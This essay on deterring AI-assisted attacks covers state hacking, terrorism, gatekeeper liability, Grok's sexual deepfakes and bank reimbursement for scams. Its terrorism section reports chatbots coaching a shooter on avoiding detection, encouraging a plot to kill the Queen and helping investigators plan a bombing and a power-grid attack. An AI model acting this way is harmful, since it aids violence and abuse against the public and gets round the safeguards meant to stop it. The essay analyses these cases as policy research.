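In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (winter 2016–17), the political scientist Joseph Nye described four ways to restrain a hostile state: punishment, denial, entanglement and norms. Entanglement means that an attack would also hurt the attacker because the two economies depend on each other. Norms are rules that a state follows because breaking them would damage its reputation and influence. Nye was writing about hacking, but his argument applies equally to hacking with AI.

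| Route | What holds the state back | Must the victim know who did it? | China | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | Sanctions, expulsions, trade measures, retaliation | Yes | Has a great deal to lose | Has already lost most of it |
| Denial | The attack fails or costs too much | No | Skilled agencies still get through | Freezing stolen money shrinks the gain |
| Entanglement | The damage spreads back to the attacker | No | Depends on foreign trade and the internet | Barely connected to the world economy |
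| Norms | Loss of standing with other states | To some extent | Accepted a rule on commercial spying in 2015 | Has little standing to lose |

Nye uses a dispute inside the Chinese government to illustrate entanglement. In 2009 the army urged the government to sell some of China's huge dollar holdings to punish the United States for selling arms to Taiwan. The central bank pointed out that this would be very expensive for China too, and the government sided with the bank.

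Punishment requires attribution, which Nye regards as a matter of degree. A government can act on secret intelligence that would never satisfy a court, and the attacker can't be sure how much its opponents know. The public is harder to convince. After North Korea attacked Sony Pictures in 2014, American officials didn't want to reveal how they knew who was responsible, and many technical experts doubted the accusation. A press leak then suggested that the United States had access to North Korean networks, which reduced the doubts but exposed a valuable source. Hasty attribution can also be wrong. Many people blamed Russia for a large theft of data from the bank JPMorgan Chase, but prosecutors later traced it to a criminal gang.

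Once a government has decided who is responsible, its responses range from naming the state publicly, through expelling diplomats, imposing sanctions and hacking back, to using force. It can also use trade law, for example to bar imports that a company made with stolen secrets. Nye notes that trade officials dislike bringing such disputes into their negotiations, and that some companies would rather accept a theft than risk reprisals.

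The American response to Russia in 2016 shows how hard it is to judge whether a threat worked. In September, President Obama reportedly warned Vladimir Putin about interfering in the US election, and eight days before the vote his administration sent another warning over a hotline. Russian hacking seemed to slow, which the administration counted as a success, but critics replied that the Russians had already achieved their main goals. In December, Obama expelled 35 Russian diplomats and imposed sanctions, too late to affect that election. Even so, Russia later hired a firm to run the Doppelganger disinformation campaign.

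Nye thinks it may be easier to deter a major state from an act of force than to deter lesser attackers from lesser harm. He quotes the political scientist Jon Lindsay, who wrote that "deterrence works where it is needed most, yet it usually fails everywhere else". Spying, theft and propaganda fall below the level that would justify a military response, and both Chinese operations that used AI do too.

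### The 2015 agreement

The best candidate for successful deterrence is the case of Chinese commercial spying. The United States maintained that governments may spy for political and military reasons but not to help their companies, a distinction that China rejected. In May 2014, American prosecutors indicted five Chinese army officers for stealing intellectual property. China responded by boycotting a joint committee on cyber issues, so the indictment at first looked counterproductive. In the summer of 2015, the Obama administration raised the possibility of sanctions, shortly before President Xi Jinping was due in Washington. On 25 September, as Nye recounts, the two presidents promised that their governments would not hack to steal intellectual property for commercial gain, or knowingly help anyone else do so.

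The security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that the intrusions it attributed to groups in China had fallen by about 90 per cent in two years. But the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. The indictment might have started it by showing the Chinese army that Americans could identify its officers by name. Xi was also tightening his control of the army and pursuing corruption, which would have discouraged officers from hacking for companies on the side.

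The hackers may also have become better at hiding, or the army may have passed work to civilian spies whom FireEye found harder to detect. But this probably doesn't explain the whole fall. If the hackers had become twice as hard to detect, a 90 per cent fall in detected intrusions would still mean an 80 per cent fall in the real number. They would have had to become ten times harder to detect for the real number to have stayed the same.

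Whatever caused the fall, commercial spying continued. In December 2018 the US Justice Department charged two men it linked to China's Ministry of State Security over a long campaign against technology companies. China also went beyond stealing information. In May 2023 the US government warned about Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had penetrated American infrastructure. Statecraft & Strategy's *A Widening Chinese Challenge in Cyberspace* (2026) treats that warning as the point when the Chinese threat matured. In *The Cyber Gap* (2026), a Council on Foreign Relations report, Ferren, Segal and Doshi say that China keeps dormant access to water, energy and transport systems so that it can cause havoc in a conflict. They conclude that American attempts to deter China have not changed its behaviour.

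That conclusion may be too broad. China has had access to these systems for years and hasn't used it to switch anything off. This is consistent with deterrence through economic entanglement, since wrecking the American economy would also hurt Chinese exporters. Entanglement would offer much less protection in a war over Taiwan, when most trade between the two countries would already have stopped.

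The 2015 US threat against China probably had some effect for a while, and it had unusual advantages. The United States asked China to give up only one kind of spying, so Xi could agree and let his intelligence services continue the rest. The United States also had valuable trade to withhold, and it could withdraw the threat if China complied.

### North Korea and the Binance theft

On 28 October 2026 the United States sanctioned ten people and one entity over schemes in which North Korean IT workers defraud American companies, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*. On or about the next day, hackers stole more than $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea's TraderTraitor group, according to Greig's (2026) *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance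 theft*. The new sanctions targeted a different scheme and could not have been expected to stop a theft already under way, but years of heavy sanctions on North Korea had not prevented it either.

AI seems to have played a small part. Futurism reported in November 2026 that Binance's investigation had found months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The laundering was automated, with funds moving to a new wallet every 25 seconds, but Tom Robinson, co-founder of the analytics firm Elliptic, thought people were probably supervising ordinary software, not an AI agent. The case is mainly useful as an example of how a state behaves when it has little left to lose, whatever tools it uses.

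A threat deters a state by making it worse off if it acts than if it holds back. North Korea is under sanctions largely because of its nuclear weapons, so most of the sanctions would remain even if its hackers stopped. Deterring the hacking therefore depends on what further penalties other governments could impose.

A sanction that cuts exports by a tenth would cost $300 billion a year for a country that exports $3 trillion of goods, but only $100 million for one that exports $1 billion, which is less than the hackers took from Binance. For the same reason, adding a twentieth year to a nineteen-year prison sentence deters few people. The former CIA director Michael Hayden told a reporter that he worried less about China than about "renegade lower-tier nation-states that have nothing to lose".

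Sanctions can even strengthen a state's motive to steal, because a dollar is worth more to a government that has few legal ways to earn one. American officials say North Korea steals cryptocurrency to get around sanctions and pay for its weapons (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*).

Sanctions on a company also take years to reach everyone who helps it. The Treasury accuses one Russian of laundering about $3.5 million for a North Korean shell company that the United States sanctioned only in March (Greig, 2026, *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*). It also suspects him of supporting another North Korean company, Alis, which has been under sanctions since 2024.

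After the Binance theft, the US State Department mainly asked other countries to enforce their existing sanctions. South Korea was considering cyber sanctions of its own but hadn't decided, according to The Korea Times' *US calls for coordinated action against N. Korean cyber threats* (2026).

Taking the money back was more promising. The US Secret Service says it began working with companies to freeze the stolen funds within minutes, and investigators put the amount frozen by early November at about $3 billion. *US cracks down on North Korean cryptocurrency-theft scheme, recovers more Binance funds* (Geller, 2026) reports that federal agents had used court orders to recover more by 13 November.

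Freezing funds may not hurt North Korea directly. Michael Barnhart, who tracks its hackers, says that TraderTraitor quickly passes stolen money to Chinese launderers for a lump sum or a percentage, so the risk of a freeze falls on the launderers. But launderers who expect to lose half of what they buy will pay less for it. In Becker's terms, freezes therefore lower the gain G for a state that doesn't care about the penalty F. The launderers may be easier to deter than the state, if the Chinese police choose to pursue them.

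Iran, which has also been under heavy sanctions, has gone beyond theft. Ferren (2026) writes in *Changing China’s Cyber Calculus* that at least 12 American states reported attacks on the industrial controllers of water utilities in July 2026, and that several utilities lost pressure. He attributes the attacks to Iran-backed hackers. In August the US cybersecurity agency warned that hackers were using an AI-generated script against controllers of this kind. If international norms protect any targets, they should have protected the water supply. In 2015 a United Nations expert group proposed restraint towards certain civilian targets, and the G20 leaders endorsed its report.

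### Measuring the effect of indictments and sanctions

There is very little quantitative evidence on whether indictments or sanctions reduce a state's later operations. Simple comparisons would be misleading because governments tend to impose these measures when hacking is getting worse. Researchers also see only detected operations and have few indictments to study.

The closest evidence is the study that found fewer denial-of-service attacks on countries that enforced the 2001 cybercrime treaty. But the treaty worked by helping police reach attackers in other countries, and an officer who hacks for her own government has no reason to fear its police.

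North Korea's thefts show at least a rough trend. The analytics firm Chainalysis puts them at more than $13 billion from 2021 to 2026, of which the Binance theft presumably makes up nearly half. The average loss per attack rose from $50 million to $185 million over that period, while the United States kept adding sanctions. If the sanctions had halved the average loss, it would have grown more than sevenfold without them. That is possible, since exchanges may have held more money to steal, but it isn't the most natural explanation. The average is also an imperfect measure of deterrence, because a deterred government might attempt fewer thefts without attempting smaller ones.

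### Threats or constant disruption

Some analysts think the way to deter states is to make threats more credible. The Stimson Center's *Beyond Denial* argues that defence alone isn't enough, and that holding states accountable for breaking international law and accepted norms would add to deterrence. On this view, a state that faces no consequences after each attack learns that it can keep attacking.

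Others think threats are the wrong way to deal with hackers who work every day. They would rather obstruct hostile operations continuously, an approach the US military calls persistent engagement. American hackers work inside foreign networks, watch for attacks being prepared and break the tools and servers that the attackers rely on.

The disagreement depends largely on how a state decides to attack. If a leader weighs each operation, the prospect of sanctions can change the decision. If an agency has a budget, a list of targets and standing orders, people who care about trade may never review a particular operation, so only obstruction will affect it. Nye makes a similar point about Iran, where the Revolutionary Guards and the foreign ministry may disagree widely about what risks are acceptable. The 2015 threat reached Xi, who could give orders to the hackers and also had to worry about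 exports.

Neither approach has a strong record against China. Ferren, Segal and Doshi find that American offensive operations have disrupted individual campaigns without meaningfully reducing China's capacity. The number of booter attacks recovered within about six weeks of the largest police takedown, and an intelligence agency has far more money than a booter operator to replace what it loses. Disabling an attacker's server also reveals that someone was inside it, and the attacker may retaliate.

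The two approaches can work together. *Deterrence in cyberspace*, Nye's essay for The Strategist, describes persistent engagement as a way to reinforce deterrence by raising an adversary's costs, as well as to stop particular attacks. Ferren and his co-authors likewise want more operations against Chinese networks and more court-approved takedowns, along with sanctions and export controls that the United States could credibly threaten. They would also make software companies liable for insecure products and use AI to repair weaknesses before anyone exploits them. Even then, they expect China to keep finding ways in.

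The US government has a programme that lets businesses help it deter cybercrime. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, defended it in September 2026 (Geller, 2026, *National cyber director defends private-sector hacking program, urges focus on security basics*). The programme would make more people available to disrupt attacks, but a company that targets the wrong server could start a dispute between governments.

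### A declared policy for AI

For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts what would most improve the security of AI systems, and a national deterrence strategy was among the ten priorities they rated most important. Under this strategy, the United States would commit in advance to responses, such as sanctions and diplomatic measures, if a foreign state stole the weights of an American model or sabotaged the infrastructure it runs on. At present, foreign governments may reasonably conclude that the risk of attacking is acceptable, because the companies that own the models are private and Washington hasn't said how it would respond.

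The plan calls for a detailed, mostly secret document to guide the government's own decisions and a shorter, vaguer public statement to influence foreign governments. The public statement would be deliberately vague because a rigid promise could force the United States into an escalation it didn't want, or damage its credibility if it failed to act. Gekker and colleagues also warn that naming the assets the government wants to protect could reveal how valuable and vulnerable they are. No US government office is currently responsible for writing such a strategy.

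The proposal covers attacks on AI systems but not attacks that use them. A declaration against misuse in general would be harder to write, partly because it would include espionage, which the United States also practises. Nye argues that governments can't ban cyberweapons as a category, because the same program can serve legitimate or malicious purposes, and should instead put certain targets off limits. AI poses the same problem, since the Claude model that the Chinese group used for spying also helped Anthropic's investigators analyse the attack. A promise to respond to sabotage of hospitals or water systems, whether or not it involved AI, would be clearer than a promise to respond to "AI misuse".

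Like the commercial theft covered by the 2015 agreement, stealing a model's weights is a specific act that a state could agree to give up. Preventing weight theft would also limit misuse, because a government that had the weights of a hosted model could run the model outside its developer's control.

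## Can penalties deter attackers driven by ideology?

A government can threaten another state's trade, but it has few ways to threaten someone who expects to die in his attack. Many officials therefore think deterrence is useless against terrorism. In 2002 President George W. Bush's administration wrote that traditional deterrence would not work against a terrorist enemy.

The opposing view is that terrorists usually depend on other people, and that groups care about success, money and support even when some members accept death. In *Deterring Terrorism* (winter 2005–06), the political scientists Trager and Zagorcheva defend this view in detail. They answer three objections: that terrorists are irrational, that they value their cause above anything a state could take from them, and that nobody can find them. Against the first, they cite research showing that groups choose tactics that advance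 their aims. They consider the second, about motivation, the hardest to answer. Against the third, they argue that states can track down members when they make it a priority, and can damage a cause without finding anyone, for example by giving aid to the government a group is fighting.

### Deterring early, and bargaining over the cause

An attack is the end of a long process, and a plotter can give up at any stage. In a simplified version of Trager and Zagorcheva's argument, a person goes on if

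s × V > d × F,

where V is the value he puts on a successful attack, s is his estimate of the chance of success, d is the chance that the police catch him at that stage, and F is what the penalty would cost him. Suppose he puts his chance of success at 5 per cent on the first day and 80 per cent on the last morning. On the first day, a threat one sixteenth as strong would stop him. Some people who would die for a certain success won't start on something that will probably fail. Laws against preparing an attack may therefore deter more than a heavier sentence for carrying one out.

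AI could weaken this early deterrence by making beginners more confident. If a chatbot raised the plotter's first estimate of success from 5 to 20 per cent, even wrongly, the threat would have to be four times as strong to deter them equally. Jaswant Singh Chail's companion chatbot, for instance, encouraged his plan to kill the Queen.

A state can also threaten a group's political goals. Trager and Zagorcheva recommend the approach that the United States and the Philippines took to the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a separatist group. The two governments accommodated some of its political goals and could withdraw the concessions if it helped al-Qaida. Trager and Zagorcheva also cite a 1996 agreement in which the Lebanese movement Hezbollah promised not to attack targets inside Israel and Israel promised not to attack Lebanese civilians. They thought the agreement had generally held, but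 Israel and Hezbollah went to war in July 2006, months after their article appeared.

They accept that nobody can deter a highly motivated group whose aims are the exact opposite of the state's, though they think few groups fit that description. Such a group may also pause its attacks only to prepare a bigger one. A criminal court can't offer political concessions, and a lone attacker who admires a movement has no organisation to bargain for him.

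*Deterrence, Terrorism, and American Values*, an essay in *Homeland Security Affairs*, argues that threats strong enough to deter members of terrorist networks would have to be more brutal than Americans would accept. The argument assumes that brutal threats deter, which the evidence mostly contradicts.

### What happened after crackdowns

Rigorous studies are scarce. LaFree and Dugan's *Research on Terrorism and Countering Terrorism* (2009) describes a review of more than 20,000 articles that found only seven evaluations of at least moderate rigour.

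One of the better studies concerns Northern Ireland. LaFree, Dugan and Korte (2009), in *The Impact of British Counterterrorist Strategies on Political Violence in Northern Ireland*, examined six British measures between 1969 and 1992. They used a Cox proportional hazard model, which estimates whether the risk of another attack rises or falls after a measure begins. According to a summary by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, the risk rose after three of them:

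- internment, the detention of nearly 2,000 suspects without trial
- a policy of treating jailed terrorists as ordinary criminals, combined with handing responsibility for security to the local police
- the killing of three members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) in Gibraltar

Two measures had no apparent effect. Only Operation Motorman, a surge of more than 30,000 troops, reduced the risk of attacks. The troops also retook districts that the IRA had controlled, so the risk may have fallen as much because attacks became harder to carry out as because the IRA feared punishment.

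The death toll after internment began on 9 August 1971 shows how severe a backlash can be. Irish Echo's *Internment and its calamitous fallout* reports that the conflict had killed 31 people that year before internment, about one a week, and killed another 35 in the last three weeks of August. Violence was already growing, so internment may not explain the whole increase.

Dugan and Chenoweth (2012), in *Moving Beyond Deterrence*, asked whether rewards work better than punishment. Becker's rule compares crime with the alternative, so a government can also make the alternative more attractive. With a reward R for staying peaceful, and a perceived chance r of receiving it, a person attacks if

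G > p × F + r × R.

Someone who cares little about his own punishment F may still care about R if it goes to his people.

Dugan and Chenoweth used software to find Israeli government actions in 243,448 Reuters articles, had assistants correct the results, and rated each action on a scale from full concessions to deadly force. Curfews, arrests and missile strikes counted as repressive, while peace talks and troop withdrawals counted as conciliatory. They compared each month's actions towards Palestinians with the number of Palestinian attacks the following month. The data cover 1,208 attacks between June 1987 and December 2004, leaving out 1993, for which the attack records are lost.

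Repression was not followed by a significant fall in attacks in any of the three periods studied. During the Second Intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000, each additional repressive act in a month was followed by about 2 per cent more attacks, and each additional conciliatory act by about 5 per cent fewer. At that rate, ten more repressive acts in a month would be followed by about 23 per cent more attacks.

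Conciliation had a more complicated effect in the earlier periods. Over the whole 17 years, attacks tended to increase after a few conciliatory acts and started to fall only above about eight acts a month. The fitted curve doesn't drop below its starting point until about 16 acts a month, twice the average, so making fewer concessions than that may be worse than making none.

The results offer little support for the idea that arresting suspects provokes less anger than imposing a curfew on a whole town. In the Second Intifada, the estimated increase was about 2 per cent per act for both targeted and indiscriminate repression, though the estimate for targeted acts was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

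Other research on harsh measures is mixed. Dugan and Chenoweth cite a study that found indiscriminate violence in Chechnya cut insurgent attacks by about 24 per cent over three months. Another found that demolishing the homes of suicide bombers' families reduced suicide attacks, but demolishing other Palestinian homes sharply increased them. A court that punishes people only for their own guilt could not impose either measure.

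The Israeli study also has limits. A government that expects attacks may crack down first, which would make repression look like their cause. Every month included at least one repressive act, so the data can't show what would happen without repression. Most importantly, neither study isolates the effect of ordinary criminal sentences. Dugan and Chenoweth think governments should probably keep punishing people who break the law, even where it deters nobody.

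### Who in a plot can be deterred

Large attacks need people in several roles, most of whom don't plan to die. The table applies the four tests of deterrence to each role. The last column is a judgement, since researchers haven't measured the differences.

| Role | What the person stands to lose | Likely effect of a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker who expects to die | The chance to carry out the attack | Almost none afterwards, some if the police might act first |
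| Planner or recruiter | Liberty and the group's survival | Moderate, weaker from a safe country |
| Financier | Money, businesses and reputation | Strong if investigators can trace the payments |
| Supplier | Liberty and a livelihood | Strong, if the supplier knows the purpose |
| Online sympathiser | A job or school place, and the family's good opinion | Strong, if the person knows the act is a crime |

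Trager and Zagorcheva think financiers of terrorist groups are sometimes less fanatical than other members. Investigators can't find every financier before an attack, but after a large one they can focus on tracing the money behind it, which warns other potential donors.

Deterring one person weakens a group only if it can't easily replace them. Trager and Zagorcheva concede that terrorist networks can usually replace members. The hardest people to replace have been those with money or technical skill, and a chatbot that answers technical questions could make groups less dependent on the skilled ones.

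The bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025 involved two of these roles. The bomber died, so no court could punish him. Federal prosecutors charged another man with supplying him with chemicals. The second man left for Europe days after the attack, which suggests that he feared arrest. If the charges were true, any fear he had beforehand did not stop him from supplying the chemicals. He died in custody before trial.

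The prospect of a shorter sentence can also lead accomplices to inform on each other, as it can in fraud rings. Italy offered leniency to members of the Red Brigades, a left-wing terrorist group, whose information led to other members' arrest.

### Attackers who consulted chatbots

*Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), from the think tank International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, identifies at least eleven extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. Small Wars Journal (2025), using its own database, also reports a notable rise in such cases that year, particularly among lone attackers. Public information about the motives of the people involved is often thin, and some had no clear ideology.

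The FBI said the Palm Springs bomber used an AI chat program to prepare his attack, which it called terrorism. On 1 January 2025, a US soldier shot himself in a truck outside a Las Vegas hotel just before the truck exploded. Police said he had asked ChatGPT questions beforehand. He left notes describing the explosion as a wake-up call, not a terrorist attack. Prison could not have deterred either man at the end, since neither survived to serve a sentence.

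In May 2025, a 16-year-old stabbed three fellow pupils in Pirkkala, Finland. DW reports that he wrote a manifesto with ChatGPT's help. Cook (2026), in *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11*, reports that he allegedly shared it in WhatsApp groups and asked on social media for someone to save a video of the attack and give it to him after his release. He evidently expected to survive, and had thought about being locked up and regarded it as temporary. The manifesto gave no political motive, only a wish to do something "significant" and "exciting". The EU's counter-terrorism coordinator, Bartjan Wegter, says attackers like this want status in online communities, so press coverage of the crime may be part of the reward.

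The attacker who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026 worried about discovery beforehand. Novinky.cz's *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI* (2026), a Czech news report, says OpenAI had closed her account for discussing gun violence eight months before the attack but did not alert the police. She then opened another account. AP's *ChatGPT helped Canada school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026) reports that chat logs quoted in a lawsuit show she told ChatGPT about the ban and it coached her on avoiding detection. AP does not identify an ideology behind the attack, and the logs come from a party suing OpenAI.

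Her case suggests why the certainty of being caught still matters to people who don't fear prison. An attacker who would accept any sentence afterwards may still put off or abandon a plan that the police seem likely to discover. In practice, the threat of arrest works as deterrence by denial, because being caught early would stop the attack.

Some plotters are very young. A Sydney boy who had just turned 14 when he prepared a terror attack in 2024 later said he had used AI in his plans. A court gave him a three-year community order, according to Hindustan Times' *Teen who admitted planning terror attack in Sydney says he used AI* (2026). About a third of the 486 people arrested over terrorism in the EU in 2025 were under 18, Cook reports. Boys of this age have a great deal to lose and may not yet be firmly committed, so a police visit at the first sign of interest could work better than the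 threat of decades in prison. In a report on 2023 published on a UK government website, Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism laws notes mental illness among lone attackers, which makes them less likely to weigh penalties.

### How much the AI helped

These cases show that attackers use chatbots, but not that the attacks would have failed without them. After the Las Vegas explosion, OpenAI said ChatGPT had given only information that was already public. Novinky.cz reports that Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that monitors extremists online, counts more than 30 public cases of AI use in violence and links them to more than 70 deaths. That figure includes everyone killed in the attacks, whether or not AI contributed to their deaths. EU countries alone reported 45 terrorist attacks in 2025, about half of which failed or were foiled. AI therefore seems to be used in only a minority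 of plots, although investigators may miss its use or not announce it.

Groups use chatbots too. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that an al-Qaeda-aligned cell consulted ChatGPT before the deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025. ICCT cites Cambridge researchers' interviews with members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, who said they used chatbots "a lot" and had improved their weapons and tactics. Fighters may exaggerate, but they have little obvious reason to credit a chatbot for their own skill.

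Safeguards stop some of this help. When Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 models, about a third gave answers the group considered useful to terrorists. US federal investigators posing as ordinary users got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan a bombing and an attack on the power grid (Meyer, 2026, *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*). Nobody tried to carry out the plans, so the test gives little evidence of whether they would have worked.

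According to a theory that Broekaret and Clarke discuss, terrorists tend to adopt technology that is cheap, simple and easy to buy. Chatbots are all three. At present, they probably help terrorists most by saving time and encouraging beginners. More capable models could change this, particularly for weapons that could kill thousands. A single failure to deter an attack with such weapons would be catastrophic.

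### Fewer accomplices, fewer informants

An attacker who asks a chatbot for advice may not need to ask a person. Islamic State used to rely on "virtual planners", members in conflict zones who coached sympathisers abroad over social media. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW that lone attackers have to some extent turned to AI for this support, though AI hasn't replaced people entirely.

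The law might frighten any accomplice into refusing to help, or persuade them to talk. If each accomplice has an independent 10 per cent chance of exposing the plot, the police have a 41 per cent chance of hearing about it when there are five accomplices (1 − 0.9⁵) and a 10 per cent chance when there is one. An attacker who works alone faces none of this risk, and no longer needs the financiers and suppliers who were the easiest people to deter.

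The attacker may still give himself away. The Finnish boy posted his manifesto to WhatsApp groups, where many people could have reported it. Unless the attacker runs a model at home, the chatbot provider's staff may also notice plans that an accomplice would once have known about. The Tumbler Ridge case shows that noticing isn't enough if nobody tells the police and the user can open another account. According to DW, members of some extremist channels split the cost of a ChatGPT subscription, so one account name might lead investigators to several people.

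### Activists who want a trial

Some people break the law for a cause without meaning to hurt anyone, and accept arrest as part of the protest. Martin Luther King wrote from jail in Birmingham, Alabama, in 1963 that someone who breaks an unjust law should do it openly and be willing to accept the penalty. A campaigner might clone an oil executive's voice, publish a fake apology for climate change, and then confess to the police, who would not need to trace the recording.

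A trial gives her publicity, and its value to her, T, offsets the penalty. Becker's rule becomes: break the law if

G > p × (F − T).

If she would pay $10,000 to avoid the sentence but values the publicity at $50,000, T is larger than F, and a greater chance of prosecution makes the act more attractive. A sentence severe enough to reverse this would probably be out of proportion to the harm, and could win her more supporters. A modest fine and an order to remove the recording would give her less to publicise. Her followers may be easier to deter, because most of them would get the same criminal record but less attention.

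Defendants can claim an ideological motive after getting caught, as Steve Kramer did over the fake Biden calls. An activist who wants a trial normally gives her name at the start.

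## Does it work better to penalise the companies in between?

Most AI misusers depend on a company that is easier to threaten than they are. A provider runs the model, an app store lists the nudify app, a platform shows the picture and a bank moves the money. Most of these companies have a known address and money to lose. By contrast, a campaigner who wants a trial may welcome a penalty, and an intelligence officer abroad can ignore one.

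Lawyers call this approach gatekeeper liability. The standard account is by the law professor Reinier Kraakman, who asked in *Gatekeepers* (1986) when the law should penalise people who neither committed a wrong nor chiefly profited from it, but could have prevented it. An accountant who refuses to sign false accounts, for instance, can stop a fraud without frightening the client at all. Kraakman thought the approach was likely to succeed under four conditions:

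- The wrong is serious, and no practicable penalty deters the people who commit it.
- The gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to intervene.
- The gatekeeper can and will stop the act reliably, even if the wrongdoer looks for another gatekeeper.
- Legal rules can lead the gatekeeper to detect the act at a reasonable cost.

The table applies the last three conditions to AI misuse. The entries are judgements, not measurements.

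| Company | Its own reason to stop misuse | Can it stop the act? | Can it detect the act cheaply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a hosted model | Reputation | Yes, unless the misuser switches to an open-weight model | Often for sexual images, rarely for scam letters |
| Maker of a nudify app | None, because misuse is the product | Yes, by closing | Yes, nearly every use is misuse |
| App store | Reputation | Only for apps, not websites | Yes, if the app advertises what it does |
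| Social media platform | Weak, because shocking posts attract attention | It can stop the spread but not the making | Yes, once a victim reports the image |
| Bank | Weak, if the customer bears the loss | Often, by holding the payment | Partly, from unusual payments |

The maker of a nudify app is itself an offender, so it makes little sense to treat it as a gatekeeper. The other four mostly do lawful business and don't want to lose it.

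Companies like these meet the tests of deterrence better than most individuals. They employ lawyers who know the penalties, they can't easily hide, and they gain very little from any one misuser. Suppose it costs a platform $20 in staff time to deal with a victim's request to remove an image. American law now sets a penalty of up to $53,088 for each failure to do so. By Becker's rule, the platform should deal with the request if it thinks the chance of the maximum penalty is more than about 1 in 2,650.

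### Removing images within 48 hours

That penalty comes from the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which also makes it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had 48 hours after a valid request to remove an intimate image and any duplicates. *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a guide by the law firm Orrick, explains that the duty covers websites, apps and online services that give users a forum for their own content. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the duty and has set up a website where victims can report platforms that ignore their requests.

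*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes an experiment on X before the Act that suggests why a legal duty might matter. When researchers reported intimate images as non-consensual, X removed none of them in three weeks, but when they reported copyright infringement, X removed the images quickly. At the time, American copyright law exposed platforms to damages if they ignored copyright complaints, but no comparable federal law protected the person in the picture.

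Nobody has yet measured whether the 48-hour duty has reduced the number of deepfakes online. The duty can limit harm only after an image is published, and only if the victim finds it. Medeiros and colleagues also found that users of deepfake forums knew the Act threatens platforms and people who share images, but not those who request them or teach others to make them.

The FTC has also sent warning letters to 12 nudify services. It objects that they have no process for victims to request removal, though its template letter notes that this isn't a formal finding. A service that added a removal form might satisfy the FTC on this point and keep selling fake nudes.

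### What happened after the Grok scandal

In late December 2025, users of X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly, so users could create and publish a sexual deepfake with a single request. Several teams measured what followed.

| Dates | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 22–30 December | All images Grok posted on X | 311,762 |
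| 31 December–8 January | All images Grok posted on X | More than 4.4 million |
| 25 December–1 January | Sampled images showing people in minimal clothing | 53% |
| 13–14 January | Sampled images showing people in minimal clothing | Under 10% |
| 19 February–27 March | Sampled image conversations in which Grok sexualised a person on request | About 3% |

The totals come from *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation that estimated at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images sexualised women. The clothing figures are from AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), and the last figure is from Fontana and colleagues. The 3 per cent can't be compared directly with the earlier shares, because a picture of someone in a swimsuit isn't always abuse. Even so, the fall to under 10 per cent within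 two weeks is large.

On 8 January X limited image requests to paying users, and a week later it said it had stopped Grok's account from editing images of real people into revealing clothing. By then French, British and Californian authorities had opened investigations, the European Commission had ordered X to preserve its records, and Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok. X changed its product before any of these authorities had fined it over the images. Public disgust may have mattered as much as the legal threat, since the two came at the same time.

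Conger and colleagues found that the restrictions didn't extend to Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual content in private. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports that Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, had no power to investigate the standalone Grok service over illegal images. This is what one would expect from a company that gives way only where the law can reach it, though X may simply have cared more about pictures that everyone could see.

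The threat of a fine hadn't made X careful beforehand. British law had required platforms to assess the risk of illegal content since March 2025, and Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) notes that fines can reach 10 per cent of worldwide revenue. In the EU, X had filed three annual risk reports without assessing Grok, according to Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026), which also cites documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Ofcom's case was still open in mid-October 2026, and the Commission hadn't decided its own by early December. If a large fine takes more than a year to arrive, a company may give it little weight, much as a burglar gives little weight to the later years of a sentence.

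Smaller, quicker interventions have changed behaviour. When Ofcom told X that some unverified accounts could see pornography, X fixed the fault at once. In September 2026 a pornography provider introduced age checks as Ofcom fined it £730,000, according to Ofcom's *Porn site deploys age checks* (2026). After the EU fined X €120 million over a separate matter, it proposed remedies, which the EU accepted in July 2026, according to Boursorama.

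Penalising a platform can also help the police find users. Fontana and colleagues found that 170 people who asked repeatedly made 56 per cent of the abusive requests in their sample, and nine of them made a fifth. X could ban those nine quickly. In *Grok'd*, the research group Centre for Information Resilience reports finding full or partial location data for 20 of the most persistent accounts.

### Making banks pay for scams

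Britain has tried the same approach on banks, and there is better data on it. In an authorised push payment scam, the fraudster persuades the victim to send the money, perhaps with a cloned voice. Since October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of these scams, up to £85,000 each. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half. Receiving banks previously had little financial reason to look for scammers among their own customers.

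Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, found that losses in the rule's first year were about 21 per cent lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The share of losses that victims got back rose from 54 to 65 per cent. The losses they did not get back include payments the rule doesn't cover, such as many transfers to cryptocurrency exchanges. For claims the rule does cover, the regulator says that firms now reimburse 97 per cent.

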